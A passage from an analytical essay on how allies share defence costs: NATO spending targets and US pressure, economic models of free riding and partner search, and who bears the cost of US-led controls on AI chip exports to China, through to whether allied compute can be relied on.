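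The allies also agreed to submit annual plans showing a credible path to the 3.5%, and to review the arrangement in 2029. They said they would count direct contributions to Ukraine's defence, presumably toward the second part, because NATO's definition of core spending still excludes them.

Allies have found the looser target easier to meet. NATO expected 17 allies to reach 1.5% in 2026 but only five to reach 3.5%. Italy planned to raise its combined spending to 2.8% of GDP that year, and Reuters' *Analysis-NATO defence push already strains Europe's budgets* (2026) reports that most of the increase would come from domestic security, such as police duties. Italy's pledge may therefore do little to protect Estonia. A year after the summit, NATO (2026) put defence and security spending across the alliance at around 4% of GDP.

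NATO officials check the figures that members submit. They asked Czechia, Slovenia and Albania to review and resubmit their numbers before the revision that put all three below 2% for 2025, according to Reuters. Andrej Babiš, the Czech prime minister, then promised at the Ankara summit to add 36 billion koruna and reach 2% the following year, according to the Government of the Czech Republic's *Prime Minister Babiš at the NATO Summit* (2026).

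Spain endorsed the 5% goal but said it could meet NATO's military requirements for less, and got an exemption. Its government refuses to go above 2.1%. During the Ankara summit in July 2026, Donald Trump called for an end to trade with Spain (ABC News, *Trump calls for US to cut off trade with Spain*, 2026). *Spanien und der US-Präsident* (Wandler, 2026) describes him as suddenly tame towards Spain soon afterwards, while Prime Minister Pedro Sánchez held firm.

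The pledge's long deadline is another weakness, because most of the leaders who made it will have left office by 2035. Britain announced an extra £15 billion for defence shortly before the Ankara summit, but a third of it was unfunded. The economist Ana Boata told Reuters that the target "can change any time" after Trump, and that arms companies were therefore reluctant to expand. Germany's promise is more convincing, because Germany has exempted defence from its strict borrowing limits and plans to double defence spending by 2030.

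Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, said the allies would never have agreed to spend 5% of GDP without pressure from Trump, according to Agence Europe's *Allies commit to spending 5% of their GDP on defence by 2035*. Rutte needed Trump's support, so he had good reason to flatter him. Still, the cluster of allies spending just above 2% also points to political pressure.

### Threats of abandonment

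A protector can also make its allies doubt that it will defend them, so they rely less on its arms. In the earlier example, a country bought over a third more arms when it put the chance of help at two in three than when it was certain of help. A believable threat to withhold help can therefore raise an ally's spending even if the protector withdraws no troops.

Olson and Zeckhauser doubted that anyone would believe such a threat from the United States, but they had in mind a threat to disarm altogether. Pulling troops out of one country would do the United States much less harm. The political scientist Brian Blankenship argues that threats of this kind have often worked. According to E-International Relations' article on alliances and military spending, allies are more likely to believe a threat from a protector that is short of money or under pressure at home to reduce its commitments,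 and they are more likely to respond if they face a serious enemy.

West Germany became one of NATO's biggest spenders and bought American equipment, even though hosting about 250,000 American troops might have encouraged it to free ride. In the 1970s, Washington got South Korea to do much more for its own defence but had little success with Japan, which hosted as many American troops and had an economy 25 times as large. West Germany and South Korea each shared a land border with an enemy, while the sea protected Japan. This fits the argument, but exposed countries have more reason to arm even without threats from Washington, so the comparison can't show how much those threats added.

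The United States tried the method again in 2026. Trump had already threatened not to defend allies that spent too little. In June his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, announced a review of American forces in Europe. Reuters (2026) quotes him as saying that "some countries will fail" it. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, replied that Europeans had long known about American plans to withdraw troops and were already doing more.

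Hegseth also said that America would cut its "dues" to NATO where allies didn't spend with urgency. The South China Morning Post puts these payments at about $790 million for 2026. Cutting them would put little pressure on governments that had just raised their spending by more than $90 billion in a year. Because the payments go into a common fund, the cut would also hurt allies that have met their targets. Moving troops, by contrast, lets the United States single out the ally it wants to influence.

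If these threats also convince the enemy that the United States won't fight, deterrence fails just as the allies are trying to strengthen it. Even if the enemy still prepares to face the whole alliance, an arms race can go higher because the allies give less weight to each other's arms, as in the model of two blocs. PBS's *Hegseth appears out of step in criticisms of NATO allies* reports that Rachel Ellehuus, who heads the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, called Hegseth's approach "protection racket framing" that undermines trust in the American commitment.

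A protector whose threat succeeds can also lose its ally. A country that learns to defend itself needs its protector less and may look for other partners. E-International Relations' article calls this a fundamental dilemma, because the allies with the most to contribute are also the ones best able to go their own way. A protector may therefore hesitate to press them. France went as far as building its own nuclear weapons, a decision van Ypersele traced partly to doubts about America.

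### When the protector has other partners

The protector can also look for another partner. Fang and Ramsay modelled a country that wants to start a joint military action and an ally that would benefit from it. Suppose the action is worth 1 to each and costs 1.4, so neither would pay for it alone. The ally offers a contribution. The initiator can accept it or pay a search cost, c, to find another partner, whose offer is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

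If the initiator already has an offer of r, a search will improve on it by (1 − r)²/2 on average. Searching isn't worthwhile once this is no more than c, so the smallest offer that prevents a search is

r = 1 − √(2c)

When c is 0.3, this formula gives 0.23, which is less than the 0.4 the ally has to offer for the action to happen at all. The ally therefore offers 0.4 and keeps the whole gain. When c falls to 0.08, the ally has to offer 0.6, and the initiator makes a net gain of 0.2. The ally thus has to offer more when searching is easier, even if the initiator never searches.

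If c falls below about 0.03, the ally would have to offer more than 0.75 to prevent a search. It then prefers to offer less and hope that the search goes badly. Sometimes the search goes well, and the initiator leaves with its new partner.

In this model, a country can be better off with an ally, even though it then loses something by looking elsewhere, because the ally's offer insures it against finding nobody useful. With no ally and no such loss from searching, it would gain 0.18 on average, slightly less than the 0.2 above.

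Fang and Ramsay use the model to explain why NATO's other members spent more in the 1970s. Détente with the Soviet Union and the opening to China gave Washington more potential partners, so the allies had to offer more to keep its attention. When relations with Moscow worsened around 1980, America's options narrowed and the allies went back to free riding. Their explanation is plausible, but Fang and Ramsay infer the search cost from the state of world politics because nobody measured it.

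Their account of the 1990s is less convincing. They attribute the 31% fall in the other members' burdens between 1990 and 1998 to the United States finding it easier to act with other partners. But in their model, making it easier to search for other partners raises the ally's offer, even when that offer is too low to prevent a search. The collapse of the Soviet Union is a simpler explanation for the fall.

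### Charging for protection

Other countries reimbursed the United States for most of what it spent on the 1991 Gulf War. The added cost of the war was about $61 billion, of which the United States bore about $8 billion. Saudi Arabia and Kuwait paid the most, and Japan and Germany also contributed large sums. Fang and Ramsay's model suggests that whoever starts a joint action usually pays a disproportionately large share. In this case the United States supplied most of the troops but bore a disproportionately small share of the cash cost.

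The United States was in a strong position to ask for money. Iraq had already occupied Kuwait, so the Kuwaiti government needed American help to drive the Iraqi army out, and Washington could refuse. A country can't so easily withhold deterrence from an ally that it would have to defend to protect its own interests. The $61 billion covered only the extra cost of the war. American taxpayers had already paid to build the forces that fought it and kept paying for them afterwards.

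A flat fee can also have little effect. Of the two allies with incomes of 100 and 95, the richer spends 7.6 on defence and the poorer 2.6. If the poorer ally pays the richer a fee of 2, the richer has more money and raises its defence spending to 9.6, while the poorer has less and cuts its own to 0.6. The fee only replaces some of the poorer ally's own defence spending, so total defence is unchanged, and so is what each ally has left for other things.

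A fee helps the protector if the other ally was paying nothing. If the allies' incomes are 100 and 50 and the poorer one pays a fee of 2, the richer one raises its defence spending from 10 to 10.2 and keeps the other 1.8. The fee therefore shifts the burden but barely adds to the common defence. A payment does both only if it rises with each unit of defence the protector buys, as in marginal cost sharing.

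### What the leading power gets for its money

If the largest ally pays more than its share, it may be buying influence. Olson and Zeckhauser recognised that some countries might supply extra forces in return for more say over policy, and that others might accept policies they disliked so that someone else would pay. This trade tends to widen the gap in spending, because the country that gets its way values the alliance more and spends still more on it, while those that gave way value it less.

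A protector may want something in return, such as military bases, favourable trade agreements or a promise not to build nuclear weapons, according to E-International Relations' article. The Cato Institute's claim that Washington cared more about control than about fair shares fits this account. In the joint-products model, influence is another private benefit of American arms, so the United States may be exploited much less than a comparison of burdens suggests.

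The bargain is worthwhile for the United States only if the influence is worth the extra spending. On 2026 figures from ICDS, if every NATO member spent the same share of GDP and total spending stayed the same, that share would be about 2.9%. The United States would then spend roughly $80 billion a year less than it plans to. That is the most it could be paying for influence within NATO, and the real price is probably much lower, since many of its forces are meant for Asia.

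How much influence the United States gets for its spending is harder to judge. American pressure helped to get the 5% pledge, but Spain stayed out. Several allies also refused to let American forces use their bases for the 2026 US-Israeli war against Iran. American influence can fail when an ally strongly objects, so it is worth less than the word "control" suggests, though it may still be useful on less divisive questions.

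The Trump administration is asking Europeans to take primary responsibility for defending their continent, under a plan it calls "NATO 3.0". Cook and Fraser (2026) report in *NATO chief demands allies present credible plans to reach defense spending targets* that Trump has also demanded "loyalty" from the allies. If America's influence has come from paying more than its share, loyalty will be harder to get as the allies take over the cost of their defense.

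## Who bears the cost of restricting AI chips

Allies can contribute to a common effort by turning down sales as well as by spending money. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of the advanced chips that train and run AI models, and of the machines that make those chips. It has pressed its allies to do the same. The aim is to slow the growth of China's compute, the processing power it has available for AI.

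Slowing China's growth is close to a pure public good for the countries that want it. If slower growth leaves China's armed forces weaker than they would have been, Japan is safer whether or not Japanese companies gave up any sales. But a company that stops selling loses the revenue, and its country may face Chinese retaliation. Unlike a country that pays for an army and gets some protection of its own, the company gets no separate benefit from cancelling an order.

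### Which countries can block which step

No country makes advanced AI chips alone. CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies’ Current Legal Authority to Implement AI and Semiconductor Export Controls* lists the Netherlands, Germany, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan as controlling important production steps that the United States does not.

| Step | Main suppliers | Could China buy elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|
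| Chip design | United States (Nvidia) | It has designers of its own, but their best chips are weaker |
| The most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits on silicon | Netherlands (ASML), with key parts from Germany | No |
| Other chipmaking machines | United States and Japan | Often, if only one of the two stops selling |
| Manufacture | Taiwan (TSMC) | Only from a few other companies |
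| Fast memory that sits beside the processor | South Korea | Only from one large American company |

China can buy finished AI chips, make its own, or rent time on chips in foreign data centres. Making them requires every step in the table, so a country that controls an irreplaceable step can block that route by itself. This resembles the best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution counts. But blocking one route achieves little if another stays open. Dutch restrictions on chipmaking machines do less to limit China's compute if American companies sell China finished chips.

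### Backfilling

Suppose companies in two countries make interchangeable machines, and China buys 50 a year from each country. Each machine earns its seller a profit of 1 million. If one country stops selling, China buys all 100 from the other. The first country's companies lose 50 million a year in profit, the second country's gain 50 million, and China gets as many machines as before. Selling a restricted buyer what another supplier has stopped selling is called backfilling.

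Countries that supply interchangeable machines therefore face a weakest-link problem. It is harsher than the one in the chain of radar stations, because a country that keeps selling also takes its partner's customers. Whether the two countries can agree on a ban depends on how much each values keeping a machine out of China.

| Value to each country of keeping one machine out of China | Result |
|---|---|
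| Below 0.5 million | A joint ban costs each country more than it is worth |
| 0.5 to 1 million | Both gain from a joint ban, but each gains more by selling while the other holds back |
| Above 1 million | Each will stop selling if it is sure that the other will |

If both countries stop selling, each gives up 50 million in profit and China goes without 100 machines, so the ban is worthwhile to a country only if denying China each machine is worth at least 0.5 million to it. But a country whose partner has already stopped could earn 100 million by taking all the orders, so it will join the ban only if denying each machine is worth more than 1 million to it. If the value to both countries is between 0.5 million and 1 million, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If it is above 1 million for both, only mistrust can keep them from joining the ban. A country that puts the value below 0.5 million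 isn't free riding when it refuses, because it wouldn't want the ban even if its partner complied.

In practice a rival supplier needs time to expand. If the second country can add only 30 machines in the first year, the first country's ban keeps 20 out of China. The first country loses 50 sales, or 2.5 for each machine kept out.

A supplier that nobody can undercut doesn't need its partner to restrict sales too, but it may need its partner to help pay for a ban. Suppose one country makes all 100 machines, and it and a partner each value keeping one out of China at 0.8 million. A ban is worth 160 million to the two together and costs 100 million. But the seller bears the whole cost and gets half the benefit, so it loses 20 million by imposing the ban alone. Any payment from the partner between 20 and 80 million would leave both better off than they would be without a ban.

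### The surge before the controls of 2023

The United States imposed its first broad controls in October 2022 without an agreement with its allies. An American official told Reuters at the time that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us". Exports of chipmaking equipment to China then surged. Park (2026), in *Washington needs allies to make AI export controls work*, says the United States persuaded Japan to restrict its own exports in 2023 after this surge. Japan required export licences for 23 types of equipment, and the Netherlands introduced licences for some of its machines in June 2023.

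Some of the surge was probably backfilling, because Japanese companies compete with American ones in several kinds of equipment. But Chinese chipmakers also had good reason to stock up before more countries imposed controls, which would have increased their orders from all suppliers.

When a company's sales to China rise, it is hard to tell whether it is taking over American orders or Chinese customers are buying ahead of controls. By ASML's own accounts, China provided about 14% of its revenue in 2022, 26% in 2023 and 36% in 2024. ASML can't have been taking over American orders, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines. Buying ahead is a better explanation, along with China's demand for older models that the controls didn't cover. The increase continued after the Dutch licences began, so the early Dutch controls restricted little of the trade.

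Either way, the delay weakened the controls. A machine that reaches China a month before its maker needs a licence to export it can produce chips for years. It will still need spare parts and servicing, so later American proposals have targeted servicing as well as sales.

### Whose sales are at stake

In late 2026, the US Congress was considering the MATCH Act, which would press allies to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). ASML expects China to provide about 20% of its revenue this year.

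Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from selling less advanced chips in China in its latest quarter, or $9.6 billion a year at that rate (Faisal 2026, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*). Nvidia and ASML therefore have similar dollar amounts at stake, but $9 billion is about 0.7% of Dutch national income and 0.03% of America's. This comparison somewhat overstates the Dutch loss, because ASML pays part of each machine's price to foreign suppliers and could sell some of the machines elsewhere.

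The bills would also affect the two companies' current sales differently. One would ban sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China, which are already prohibited. The MATCH Act would restrict machines that ASML sells there now. Nvidia's losses came mostly from earlier controls, and it has told investors not to count on any revenue from China.

In Olson and Zeckhauser's model, the ally that values the common good most pays the most for it. The cost of chip controls instead falls most heavily on the ally with the most sales to lose, even if it never wanted the policy. A small country can therefore lose a much larger share of its income than the United States does.

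### How Washington gets allies to match its controls

The United States began by negotiating, and reached an agreement with Japan and the Netherlands in early 2023. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, calls the agreement a political success because countries rarely coordinate export controls like these in peacetime and outside existing treaties. She credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and goodwill from working together on sanctions against Russia. But Japan and the Netherlands didn't match every American rule, such as the ban on citizens working in China's advanced chip factories.

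Allies' export controls are weaker than America's partly for legal reasons. Most allies base their controls on international agreements that are poorly suited to restricting AI chips. The main one, the Wassenaar Arrangement, has 42 members, including Russia, and all of them must agree to add an item to its list. This can take up to three years, and the founding document rules out targeting any country or group of countries. But CSIS points out that allies have found ways around this when they wanted to. The Netherlands used an EU provision on public security, and Japan used a trade law from 1949. CSIS therefore concludes that a lack of legal powers can't fully explain why allies' controls are weaker.

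The United States can also use the foreign direct product rule, which extends its controls to goods made abroad with American technology. If a Dutch machine contains a chip made with American equipment, Washington can claim the right to decide whether the machine goes to China. In December 2024 it widened the rule to cover foreign chipmaking equipment containing any chip of American origin. It defined that category so broadly that, according to CSIS, it includes effectively all the chips in the world.

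In the example of two interchangeable suppliers, such a rule solves the prisoner's dilemma because neither can sell while the other holds back. But it doesn't share out the cost. It also binds countries that value the ban at less than 0.5 million a machine, which makes them worse off. It gives foreign companies a reason to stop using American technology, which would eventually weaken the rule.

Park argues that the United States should acknowledge the uneven costs its controls impose on allied economies and offset them. This is the payment that the irreplaceable supplier in the example needed. It would be awkward in practice, because ASML would have an incentive to exaggerate its lost sales, and Congress would have to explain to voters why it was paying a profitable foreign company not to trade with China. Without compensation, allies' willingness to keep bearing these costs depends on how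 much they fear China or Washington.

### What CoCom achieved

The United States and its allies ran a similar system during the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, restricted sales of sensitive technology to the Soviet bloc. Its members were the United States, Japan and most of NATO. They met in Paris to negotiate lists of banned goods but never signed a treaty, partly because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against Soviet trade.

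CoCom's best-known failure shows how a single gap can harm every member. In 1987, American intelligence analysts discovered that Soviet submarine propellers had become much quieter. Investigators found that two companies, Toshiba in Japan and Kongsberg in Norway, had broken the rules by selling the Soviet Union advanced milling machinery. The companies kept the profits from sales that made Soviet submarines harder for all of NATO, including Norway, to track.

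Estimates of what CoCom achieved are cautious. *Hard Then, Harder Now*, a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, cites Philip Hanson's conclusion that the embargo "probably" constrained Soviet military capabilities significantly. Maurice Mountain, who ran the US Defense Department's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of about two to five years. The CIA reported shortly afterwards that weak enforcement had let the Soviet Union catch up faster than expected in the military use of integrated circuits.

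The list of banned goods also tended to grow. American officials first targeted products with clear military uses, but from the 1970s they focused more on manufacturing know-how, which civilian and military factories share. A 1976 report even argued for controls on ordinary commercial computers, because using them would make the Soviet Union better at developing advanced technology. A longer list costs sellers more and is harder to enforce, so members have more reason to cheat. When American officials were disappointed with enforcement, they imposed US rules on companies in allied countries, which set off political crises with those countries' governments.

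*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that today's controls will be harder to sustain, because China threatens most allies less directly than the Soviet Union did and trades with them far more. It also attributes much of the Soviet lag to an economy that couldn't make good use of the technology it obtained. Chinese companies can make good use of such technology, so a smuggled machine probably helps China more than it helped the Soviet Union. This makes controls harder to enforce well but increases the value of denying China the technology.

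### Retaliation and the Nexperia dispute

A seller's country may lose more than the banned sales if China retaliates. CSIS counts at least five laws that China has passed since 2020 to strengthen its own economic weapons, including powers to restrict exports to particular countries and companies, whether or not they have anything to do with AI.

Nexperia, a Chinese-owned company based in the Netherlands, makes simple chips for airbags, lighting and power systems in cars. In December 2024, the United States put its owner, Wingtech, on a list of companies that Americans can't supply without a licence. In September 2025, it extended that restriction to any company at least half owned by one on the list, including Nexperia. The Dutch government used Cold War emergency powers to take control of the company, and then suspended its Chinese chief executive.

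China responded by blocking exports of Nexperia's chips. About 70% of them went through China for assembly, testing or packaging, and carmakers couldn't easily switch to other chips because few met the same standards. Volvo and Volkswagen warned that factories might have to close. The crisis eased after Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a trade truce, under which the United States postponed its ownership rule for a year and China paused its controls on rare earths. The Dutch government later gave up control of Nexperia as a gesture of goodwill.

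Tan (2026), in *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, argues that an American decision left European industry to face Chinese retaliation alone. The Dutch government denied acting because of American pressure. But court documents show that Dutch officials told Nexperia it might get an exemption from the American restrictions if it removed its chief executive, so the new American rule seems to have influenced the Dutch government.

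The dispute over who controls Nexperia continued after the truce. In September 2026, a Chinese court froze $318 million of assets belonging to Nexperia and another Dutch company (China Daily, *Dutch chip firm assets frozen by China court*, 2026). In November, Nexperia sought $2 billion in damages from Wingtech and three others, accusing them of setting up a competing supply chain in China (Li, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*, 2026). A Dutch court then put new restrictions on Wingtech, with penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech said the ruling has no legal effect in China (Global Times, *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute*, 2026).

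Tan proposes that allies promise to retaliate together. If China cut off one country, all the others would restrict exports that China can't replace, such as machine tools or aircraft parts. Such a promise might deter China, as a military alliance deters an attack. But as in a military alliance, each member would want to leave the retaliation to the others, because every country that joined in would lose sales.

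### American sales to China

The United States has also relaxed controls that were costly for its allies to support. The Trump administration decided to allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip one generation older than Blackwell. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) notes that the administration put a 25% tariff on the chips. Making an H200 requires ASML's most advanced machines, which the Netherlands had agreed, at considerable cost, not to sell to China. Tan concludes that the decision made burden-sharing look one-sided.

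The economics supports this complaint. Dutch restraint makes it harder for Chinese companies to build a rival to the H200, so Chinese customers will pay more for Nvidia's. In that sense the United States was filling the gap left by its own ally's restraint, and taxing the sales. The amounts may have been modest. Nvidia had stopped selling H200s to China by December 2026, although Washington still allowed sales case by case.

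Congress has been trying to tighten the controls. By early December 2026, its leaders had agreed to add three bills to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for more than half a century:

- **The AI Overwatch Act** would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months. It would also target Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres.
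- **The Chip Security Act** would have the Commerce Department require companies to track advanced chips after export, to catch smuggling.
- **The MATCH Act** would give allies 150 days to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. If they didn't, the United States could impose its own restrictions on companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron.

Faisal reports that negotiators softened the MATCH Act's rules on servicing. ASML would need American permission to service restricted machines in China, but wouldn't face an outright ban.

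The first two bills would close some of the gaps that allies complain about, since they restrict American sales too, but allies oppose the MATCH Act. At a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November, Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed Dutch objections to it, according to Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026), a Chinese state agency's summary of Politico's reporting. Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said that controls between allies "must be agreed, not imposed", and that European controls were effective and nothing was leaking.

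### Pax Silica

The Trump administration has had more success recruiting partners for Pax Silica, a US-led group meant to secure AI supply chains. According to *PaxSilica AI Alliance Grows to 24 Nations* (2026), it had 24 member countries by June 2026, and 35 countries had endorsed a joint statement on AI. In November, however, only the United States and nine partners signed its San Francisco Declaration. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* says the declaration sets up five working groups and imposes no immediate trade restrictions.

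This makes Pax Silica much cheaper to join than a chip ban. A member keeps its Chinese customers and can hope for private benefits such as new factories or a more reliable supply of parts. Pax Silica could still help chip controls indirectly. Moving a supply chain out of China is expensive for the country that goes first, and Tan argues that others will free ride unless they invest together. If members jointly reduced their dependence on China, retaliation would hurt them less and they could more easily adopt stricter controls.

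So far the sums are small. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026) mentions a proposed fund of $250 million and a $50 million project to verify cargo in Panama, and raises the question of who will pay for them. Even if the whole fund went to ASML, it would cover less than 3% of the sales that the MATCH Act puts at risk.

### Do the controls slow China down?

Whether an ally should accept these costs depends on whether the controls work. Tan says joint restrictions on equipment have kept China from making advanced chips at the scale or quality of its Western competitors. Chatham House accepts that controls limit Chinese companies' compute, but argues that this won't stop China from developing advanced AI. Developers can get more out of the chips they have by improving their algorithms, and smuggling is widespread. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told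 senators in December 2026 that smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China.

Chatham House's main example is DeepSeek, a Chinese company that built highly competitive models despite the controls. But CSIS reports that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on H800 chips, which the United States didn't restrict until October 2023. R1 is therefore stronger evidence of how narrow the first controls were than of what a company can do without good chips.

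ASML makes a different objection, that a forced blockade would speed up China's development of its own equipment, according to *美拟收紧对华芯片设备出口 荷兰国会力挺ASML* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. ASML wants to keep its customers, but the reasoning is sound. Chinese chipmakers that can't buy foreign machines have to buy domestic ones, and those orders pay for research and give Chinese toolmakers practice. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes Huawei recovering from American sanctions in a similar way, by developing its own technology and moving into new products.

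Controls can slow China now and speed it up later. Suppose they halve China's compute at once but raise its yearly growth from 50% to 60%. China then needs almost 11 years to reach the level it would have had without the controls. If growth rises to 75% instead, it needs about four and a half years. Someone who expects AI to transform military power within five years could support the controls in either case, while someone thinking about the chip industry in 2040 might oppose them in both. It is hard to estimate how much the controls raise growth because China was already subsidising its chip industry before 2022.

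Whether ASML is right matters more to some allies than to others. If it is, the Netherlands loses sales to China now and faces a Chinese competitor later, in exchange for a delay that benefits everyone. The United States would also lose some equipment sales, but it values the delay more.

### Free riders or sceptics?

American officials have long suspected allies of leaving the work to others. Tan thinks Europeans need to dispel the impression that they are free riding and accept that cooperating with Washington will bring retaliation from Beijing. An ally that agrees China's AI is dangerous but keeps selling to China because others have stopped is free riding. It may be doing worse than an ally that neglects its army, since replacing the sales its partners gave up undoes part of their contribution.

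But an ally can refuse because it would lose more from the policy than it would gain. *Hard Then, Harder Now* points out that the United States has more at stake in its military rivalry with China than its partners do, while Europe and East Asia have more at stake in trade. In the two-supplier example, a partner like this places a lower value on each machine denied and earns a higher profit on each machine sold, which can easily move it from the second row of the table to the first.

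The Netherlands has withheld its most advanced lithography machines from China, although no other country can supply them and it bears most of the cost. The United States gets much of the benefit from this restriction and loses few sales, so the simple charge of free riding doesn't fit the Dutch very well. The dispute over the MATCH Act is mainly about older machines and their servicing, where the Dutch government says it should decide for itself.

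The MATCH Act would bind Japanese companies as well as ASML, so the Netherlands can't be opposing it for fear of losing orders to Japan. An ally held back only by mistrust of the others should welcome a rule that restricts them all. The Dutch must have another reason to object, such as doubt that the controls are worth their cost, unwillingness to let Washington decide, or a wish to get something in return. A serious offer of compensation would help distinguish these motives, because it would remove the cost without changing who decides.

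## Whether an ally's computing power and AI models can be counted on

The United States could compensate allies for giving up sales to China with access to its own chips and AI models. That access would be worth a lot to them only if they could rely on it. A country that trusts its ally's data centres can build fewer of its own, much as a country that trusts its ally's army can keep a smaller one. How far the comparison holds depends on what the allies share.

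### What there is to share

The AI assets that allies might pool differ a great deal on the two tests of a pure public good.

| Asset | Does one ally's use leave less for others? | Can the owner cut an ally off? | Model that fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute | Yes | Yes | Ordinary purchase, or a paid club |
| Access to an AI model | Only through the compute it takes | Yes | Paid club |
| Deterrence by forces that use AI | Hardly | Only by breaking a promise | Joint products |
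| Cyber defence | Not for repairs to common software | Sometimes | Joint products |
| Published results of safety tests | No | No | Pure public good |

A paid club shares something only with members who pay, as a private swimming pool does, so no country can free ride on it. Its members worry instead that the owner may change the rules.

A chip can't run a British calculation and an American one at the same time. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) assumes in its financial model of data centres that chips are busy 70% of the time, so an owner may often have some to spare. But a crisis in which an ally needed extra compute would probably leave the United States short of it too. Allies also compete to buy chips. A single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), and when chips are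 scarce, sales to Japan leave fewer for the United States.

A trained model doesn't wear out. Suppose one costs 100 to train and is worth 15 to each of ten allies. Its total value of 150 makes it worth building, but if nobody could be excluded, each ally would prefer to let the others pay. Because the owner can refuse access, it can cover the cost by charging each ally 10. The allies also pay for compute each time they use the model.

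An ally that has a copy of a model's weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, can keep running it on its own computers whatever the developer decides. Leading American companies mostly sell remote access instead, which they can switch off within hours. Phillips-Robins and colleagues point out that even a local copy would fall behind without the developer's updates.

If AI makes American forces better at stopping an attack, Japan benefits much as it does from any other American weapon, while the United States gets the extra benefit of deciding how to use the AI. This is an inference from the older theory, since nobody has yet measured how allies' defence budgets respond to each other's AI.

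Cyber defence is more mixed. Suppose an American company uses an AI model to find a flaw in widely used software, and the software's maker fixes it. Everyone who installs the fix is safer, allies and rivals alike, so the repair is a public good. But searching one hospital's network for flaws mainly helps that hospital. And until a flaw is fixed, anyone who knows about it can exploit it, so it matters a great deal which countries get the best tools first.

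### Who has the compute

The United States has most of the world's AI compute by any measure. The table compares three estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* tracks where chips have ended up since 2022, Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate where advanced clusters were located in 2025, and Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives a projection for 2031.

| | United States | China | Europe | Everyone else |
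|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2022 | 72% | About 10% | Included in the next column | About 18% |
| Phillips-Robins and colleagues, 2025 | About 75% | 14% | Under 5% (EU only) | At least 6% |
| Europe 2031, forecast for 2031 | Just under 70% | About 15% | About 5% | About 11% |

"Everyone else" includes Malaysia and the Gulf states as well as Japan, Britain and South Korea, so America's allies together hold less than a fifth of the world's compute. Europe's major publicly reported AI data centres combined appear to have less computing power than one cluster in Indiana that Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. South Korea had no large, publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation when Phillips-Robins and colleagues wrote in June 2026.

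The EU plans to support up to five "gigafactories", each with about 100,000 AI chips. By June 2025 it had received 76 expressions of interest, but a year later nobody had started building. The AI Index estimates that the world's AI compute equals that of 17.1 million H100s, a widely used Nvidia chip, and has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Even if each gigafactory chip matched two and a half H100s, all five sites together would add only about 7% to that total, which is as much as the world adds in about three weeks at its recent pace.

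Other governments mostly try to help private builders. Britain's AI Growth Zones offer cheaper electricity and faster planning approval and grid connections. France has announced €109 billion of investment commitments and prepared sites in advance. Developers plan data centres of several hundred megawatts in Japan and Australia. But building is slow in many of these countries. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that a large data centre takes about 24 months from approval to first operation in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. They calculate that a year's delay costs a typical American project about $550 million, more than a doubling of electricity prices would. If so, an ally that wants more compute should work on permits and power lines before subsidies.

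### Private money and the meaning of a burden

America's biggest technology companies will spend about $670 billion on compute in 2026, or 2% of American GDP, compared with about 3.2% for defence. Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute* finds that five of these companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

Companies like Microsoft build data centres because they expect to sell what the chips produce. A military ally can spend less on arms when its partner spends more, because the partner's arms help protect it too, but Microsoft doesn't have that reason to cut back when Japan builds a data centre. It might build less if Japan took its customers, or more if Japanese businesses began to want more AI.

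The politics also differ from those of NATO, where Washington complains about allies that buy too few weapons. If an ally builds no data centres and instead pays American companies the market price for AI, the charge of free riding doesn't fit. It would fit better if the ally relied on American AI for deterrence and contributed nothing to American security in return.

The United States has some reasons to want its allies to build data centres. Its grid is short of capacity, and many voters dislike having data centres at home. Phillips-Robins and colleagues argue that Canadian hydropower, Australian solar power and Nordic wind could relieve both problems, and that spreading sites across countries makes the network harder to knock out. In March 2026, Iran struck two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and damaged another in Bahrain.

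### When Washington changes the terms

The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 sorted countries into tiers, letting a small group of close partners buy advanced chips freely and capping sales to most others. The capped countries included Poland and the Baltic states, although they carry some of the heaviest defence burdens in NATO. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, describe the rule as an attempt to balance control over the technology, sales of American products and leverage in negotiations with other countries.

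The Harvard Law Review notes that the Trump administration rescinded the rule in May 2025, days before most of its requirements would have taken effect. The caps therefore did little direct harm. But allies had learned that a president could ration their chips, and that a successor could drop the caps within months.

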